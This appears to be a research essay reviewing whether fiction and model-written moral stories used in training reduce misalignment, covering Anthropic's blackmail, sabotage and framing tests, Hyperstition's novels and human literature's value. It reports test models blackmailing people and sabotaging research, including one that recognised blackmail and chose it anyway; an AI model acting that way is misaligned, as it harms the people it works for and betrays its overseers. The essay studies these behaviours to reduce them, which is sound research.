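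In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the prompt called the AI "Claude" than when it gave the AI a random name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. This suggests that safety training had improved a character called Claude more than it had changed the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave.

It does not show where those expectations came from. Kutasov and colleagues say science fiction is the most likely source, while Anthropic, in a statement quoted by The Next Web, blames the broader category of "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Anthropic did not test this by retraining Claude without science fiction. Tice and colleagues lowered the misalignment rate of a much smaller model by removing text about AI from its training data, but they removed news and research along with the fiction.

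### Stories about a composed AI

For their first experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had not been post-trained and gave it the text of Claude's constitution, followed by a note introducing a story that Claude had supposedly written in the constitution's spirit. The model then wrote the story. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A model trained on 14 million tokens of them and then on a general set of chats misbehaved significantly less in tests of this kind than a model trained only on the chats.

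A later set of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) portrays an AI with what the researchers call good "mental health". The AI sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narrator describes its thoughts and feelings. Many of the stories involve nothing more serious than a trying user. Adding the set to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

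The largest reduction they report for this approach, from a 65% blackmail rate to 19%, came from combining stories with other documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts. In another experiment, training on more than 300 million tokens of such documents, including some stories, lowered the rate from over 60% to 25%. The documents that weren't stories may therefore account for much of the fall to 19%.

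Kutasov and colleagues are not sure which feature of the stories matters. They believe psychological health does, but say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough. They could test this by comparing the stories with others in which the AI does the same things but the narrator leaves out its thoughts. They could also try stories about composed people, because *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that an assistant takes on traits from human characters who resemble it. Stories about a badly behaved AI would be another useful comparison, since OpenAI's results suggest that raising the subject may help regardless of how the AI in the story behaves.

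Anthropic's models trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage throughout reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's models trained on good documents ended up with little advantage on realistic tests over those trained on bad ones. But only Anthropic's reinforcement learning was aimed at making the model harmless, so the effects of good documents may last longer when later training supports them.

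### Right actions and good reasons

Anthropic's most striking results came from chat transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of situations in which an assistant could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and kept only the transcripts in which it did not do so. Training on these transcripts helped only a little, even though the situations closely resembled the tests. They then added an instruction to the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, and generated new transcripts. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to give ethical reasons without being asked.

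The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens (millions) | Misalignment rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Assistant resists temptation | 30 | 15 |
| Assistant resists temptation and gives good reasons | 30 | 3 |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 | 1 |
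| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 | about 1 |
| The same kind of advice without a final revision | about 3 | 19 |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but their comparison does not fully isolate the effect of reasons. Without the extra instruction, the assistant often ignored the unethical option, such as blackmail, so many of those transcripts did not show it recognising a temptation. The better transcripts may therefore have taught the model to notice temptations as well as to explain its refusals.

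The advice transcripts also give practice in noticing. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The engineer presents it as a technical question and mentions heat waves only as a time of high demand. Claude points out that hospitals and vulnerable people depend on power during a heat wave, and asks why an earlier automated response had cut off 47,000 customers. This is a fair example of moral perception, because Claude considers people who could be hurt and whom the user had left out.

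The tests do not measure whether the model became better at this. Before the extra training, a model noticed the moral problem, writing that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but chose blackmail anyway. Like the children who peeked at the toy, it needed to act on a rule it already knew.

There is also some evidence that models trained on the constitution learned to describe Claude's values better than they adopted them, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. But models that knew more about the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than how to describe those values.

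The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Stories about fictional AI characters who explain their good choices account for less of this result than the article claims. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations very similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

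### Forty thousand stories about kind beings

*Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction*, a forum page that Roger Dearnaley started, argues that real people are too selfish to be good role models for an AI. No AI with the right character exists yet, so someone has to invent one in fiction. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Aaron Silverbook asked for about $5,000 to produce such stories on a large scale. The money later covered a small part of the cost of generating roughly a billion tokens.

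Hyperstition first produced 500 novels and then 5,000. They retell out-of-copyright plots. Huckleberry Finn, for example, has a helpful AI companion who does not turn evil. Silverbook's *Silicon Morality Plays* explains that models without a borrowed plot lost track of storylines and failed to stop at a suitable point. The novels were still poor. Silverbook admitted that characters' names got confused, plot threads vanished, and "the words hung between them" could appear a dozen times in one book.

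The next collection had 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each. Instead of AIs, the stories feature angelic beings who are unfailingly helpful to humanity, in settings that range from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. The beings' name is a made-up string of letters. A model's earlier training data includes many stories in which AIs betray people, but it doesn't include this name, so the model has no bad associations with it. After training a model on the stories, researchers could tell it that it was one of the beings.

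Each story had to illustrate three principles from Anthropic's constitution, and some principles were hard to write about. A story about avoiding racism seemed to need a very racist character, and a story about preventing human extinction seemed to need a villain who wanted to destroy the world.

Tice and colleagues tested both kinds of fiction in midtraining. One mix had 5,219 public-domain stories with good AIs added (881 million tokens), apparently Hyperstition's novels. Another had 28,872 of the stories about the beings (346 million tokens). Models trained on either mix did much worse on the misalignment questions than models trained on the dense documents about AIs facing dilemmas that the team used in its main experiments.

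A model trained on the second mix, and told that it was one of the beings, chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model. But Tice and colleagues had also removed text about AI from its training data, which lowers the rate by itself, so the stories may not have caused the difference.

Tice and colleagues give several reasons why the comparison may be unfair to fiction. The dense documents describe the same kinds of high-stakes situations as the test questions. A novel spends most of its words on plot, scenery and other people, and its good AI is often not the main character. A small model may also be unable to apply what it learned from a gentle story to a question about seizing power.

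Hyperstition's founder went further, concluding from the results that repeatedly saying the beings are always good works better than telling stories about them. He now wants to try something as simple as a cartoon for toddlers. However, the dense documents were about AIs, not the beings, and Tice and colleagues say a direct comparison with similar documents about the beings would still be useful.

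Anthropic saw an improvement from 14 million tokens of stories, less than a sixtieth the size of the public-domain mix, so Hyperstition's problem was probably not a shortage of text. Anthropic's models were much more capable, and its stories were about the AI from the start. Its later stories also narrated the AI's decisions in detail. These differences suggest using a capable model and keeping the story on the character whose behaviour it is meant to teach.

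Huckleberry Finn is a poor choice of story to add a helpful companion to. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck has learned that helping Jim escape from slavery is theft and a sin. He writes a letter to give Jim away, remembers how kind Jim has been to him, and tears it up with the words "All right, then, I'll go to hell". He still believes that helping Jim is wrong, but he sees him as a friend. A companion who knew that slavery was wrong could tell Huck so, and the reader would have much less to work out.

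### Elias the lighthouse keeper

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story 5,000 times each. Of the stories, 51% had a lighthouse and 26.5% had a character called Elias. 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, mostly names and old-fashioned jobs such as clockmaker. The models did not get this from literature, since "Elias" was about 900 times as common in their stories as in a collection of recent novels. It was also rare in the training data of OLMo 3, which is public, and only 3.9% of the stories in that model's post-training data contained any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models towards the safest stories, away from adult content and copyrighted characters.

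The plots of model-written stories are alike too. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to the same prompts. A judge read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story was by a person and the other two were by a person and a model, an automated judge picked the human one only 31% of the time. A person's story usually resembled a model's more than another person's because the models wrote something close to the average. The morals that models gave for novels showed the same pattern. Telling the models what to avoid did little to help.

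Anthropic evidently ran into this problem too. Its instructions for writing documents banned the names Chen, Johnson, Sarah and Emily, among others. It also had Claude list about a hundred types of document, and several subtypes of each, before writing any. This probably increased variety more than banning names did.

Better prompts can reduce the sameness. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) gave models a different author's biography for each text, and the average similarity between texts fell from 0.682 to 0.580. By its measure, the models' texts within a genre varied more than human ones. But that measure compares whole texts, so stories with the same plot can score as different if their wording and setting differ. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports that Chinese models, for example, tend to reuse a plot in which a hero sets out, defeats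 an enemy and triumphs.

The difference between human and model-written stories that matters most for moral education may be how much they explain. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write a prompt for each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five models. The models' stories stated their themes more openly, and their narrators commented on those themes more often. The human stories had more morally ambiguous choices, jumped around more in time, and more often made readers reinterpret earlier scenes. A classifier given no information about style could still tell the two kinds apart with a score of 93 out of 100.

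The comparison somewhat favours the human writers, since they were good enough to be published and the models had only a short prompt. Still, it suggests that models asked for literary fiction tend to write something closer to a didactic tale.

This is not necessarily bad for training. Repetition is a good way to attach a trait to a character, and the dense documents that worked well for Tice and colleagues were more repetitive than a novel. Didactic tales also seem to help children do what they already know is right, which is roughly what the blackmail test requires. But a model trained only on stories with obvious morals gets little practice at noticing a hidden one.

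### What human literature would add

Human literature leaves more for the reader to infer than those stories do. In the scene on the bench in *The Golden Bowl*, nobody says that Adam is offering to leave England for his daughter's sake. To predict the scene well, a model would have to track what Adam and his daughter each know and are trying not to say. Anthropic's stories spell out the character's thoughts, which makes the lesson clear but leaves nothing to infer. The experiment with helpers who quietly disliked spreadsheets showed that models can learn from what a narrator only implies, though it took thousands of nearly identical stories.

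Novels also record experience. Richard Wright knew what it was like to be poor and Black in Chicago, and could include details that nobody had written down before. A model asked for a story about poverty can only recombine what it has learned from other texts. It might do this usefully, but it has no independent way to detect what all those texts left out.

Human writers leave things out too. *Chronologic* (2026), a study of how well models represent the past, warns that written records are a biased sample of how people behaved, and that a model trained on them may reduce the variation further. *Emma*, for example, tells the story of the Box Hill picnic from the point of view of the guests rather than the servants who carried the lunch. Adding more nineteenth-century fiction to the training data would give a model many more stories told from the guests' point of view.

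Pretraining data already contains a great deal of literature, so developers would mostly be giving it more weight. For instance, they could repeat it late in training, when Tice's documents had their largest effect before post-training. This would be worth doing only if the model had not already learned what it could from these books.

### Villains, dated morals and control

The objections to human literature are also serious. Novels are full of attractive villains, and Vetter and colleagues found that training examples built from text about cruel characters can make a model misbehave. Stories can also affect a model that only reads them in a prompt. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that models answered a standard set of moral questions less accurately after reading very negative narratives. This is less worrying, because a prompt does not change a model's weights, so the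 effect should end with the conversation.

Dated morals may be harder to deal with. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained small models only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper and another with invented statistics about Jewish immigrants. After a neutral opening, the larger model wrote a harmless birth notice. The prejudice appeared in response to a prompt that invited it, and it took the form of a newspaper column, so the result is weak evidence about novels in particular. But novels of the period have their own stereotypes, such as Dickens's Fagin. Developers cannot easily choose newer books, because most of those they can use without permission are about a century old or more.

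Modern text and post-training would correct much of this. Developers could also add comments to the old books, like the reflections that Minder and colleagues inserted into web pages. A comment after Fagin's first appearance could point out what Dickens was doing. This would make the lesson safer, but it would also direct the model's attention, as George Eliot's narrator directs the reader's.

The greatest advantage of model-written text is probably that developers can control it. When Anthropic had Claude revise its advice to fit the constitution more closely, the misalignment rate fell from 19% to about 1%. Developers can also test a set of stories, find its faults and generate a better set the following week. They cannot do this with *Crime and Punishment*. Its hero murders two women and spends much of the book justifying it, and a version revised to fit a constitution would lose most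 of what the reader has to judge.

This control also creates a risk. If Claude writes the stories, revises them and judges the results, its blind spots can pass from one model to the next unnoticed. Posner's complaint about critics who choose novels that confirm their own theory applies more strongly here, because a developer can have the stories written to order.

### Looking for a direct test

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains one model on literary prose and an otherwise identical one on model-written moral stories, then compares their values. The closest is *Consistency Is Not Validity*, by De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind, which uses dilemmas from the novels *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*.

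A model extracted each dilemma as a situation *P* and two duties, *D*₁ and *D*₂, in a form that a logic program could check. The program accepted a dilemma only if it was possible to fulfil either duty in that situation but impossible to fulfil both:

*P* ∧ *D*₁ is possible, *P* ∧ *D*₂ is possible, *P* ∧ *D*₁ ∧ *D*₂ is impossible

It accepted 156 of 185. The researchers then had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, write several arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of a given ethical theory. The same model compared the arguments in pairs, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to write the kind it chose.

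The model became more decisive, but its moral judgement did not improve. On ambiguous dilemmas, reordering the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. When it heard a conflict from each side in turn, it sided with the speaker almost as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%). It also accepted users' questionable assumptions more often, and its accuracy at choosing the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

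For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on dilemmas that a model had invented. This copy learned much the same way of arguing and became about equally consistent. It sided with the speaker 4.6 percentage points more often than the copy trained on literary dilemmas. This result slightly favours literature, but the researchers trained each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

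We learn very little about literature from this, because the extraction removed nearly all of it. In *Les Misérables*, for example, Jean Valjean learns that a court is about to convict another man in his place. He can give himself up, or keep silent and go on helping the town that depends on him. Those two sentences would be enough for the logic program. Hugo spends a long chapter on the night Valjean spends deciding, as he finds good reasons for the easier choice and then sees through them. Nussbaum would say that a model trained on the summary had missed the part worth learning.

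Researchers could run a better test with data from Russell and colleagues, who have thousands of human stories matched with model-written stories from the same prompts. They could train one copy of a model on the human stories, another on the matching model-written ones and a third on the same amount of ordinary non-fiction. At roughly 5,000 words each, the human stories total about 50 million words, several times as much text as Anthropic's first set of stories. Russell and colleagues have not released the human stories because of copyright, so researchers would need permission to use them.

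The choice of test would matter as much as the choice of stories. A model trained on dense documents that rehearse the answer would probably do better on questions about whether an AI should deceive its developers. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which studied a model trained only on English text from before 1930, took the useful precaution of using moral questions that contained no explicit moral vocabulary. A test of moral perception should go further and include no moral question at all. Researchers could ask the model to write up Ethan's visit for the cat rescue, and check whether the report mentions the children.
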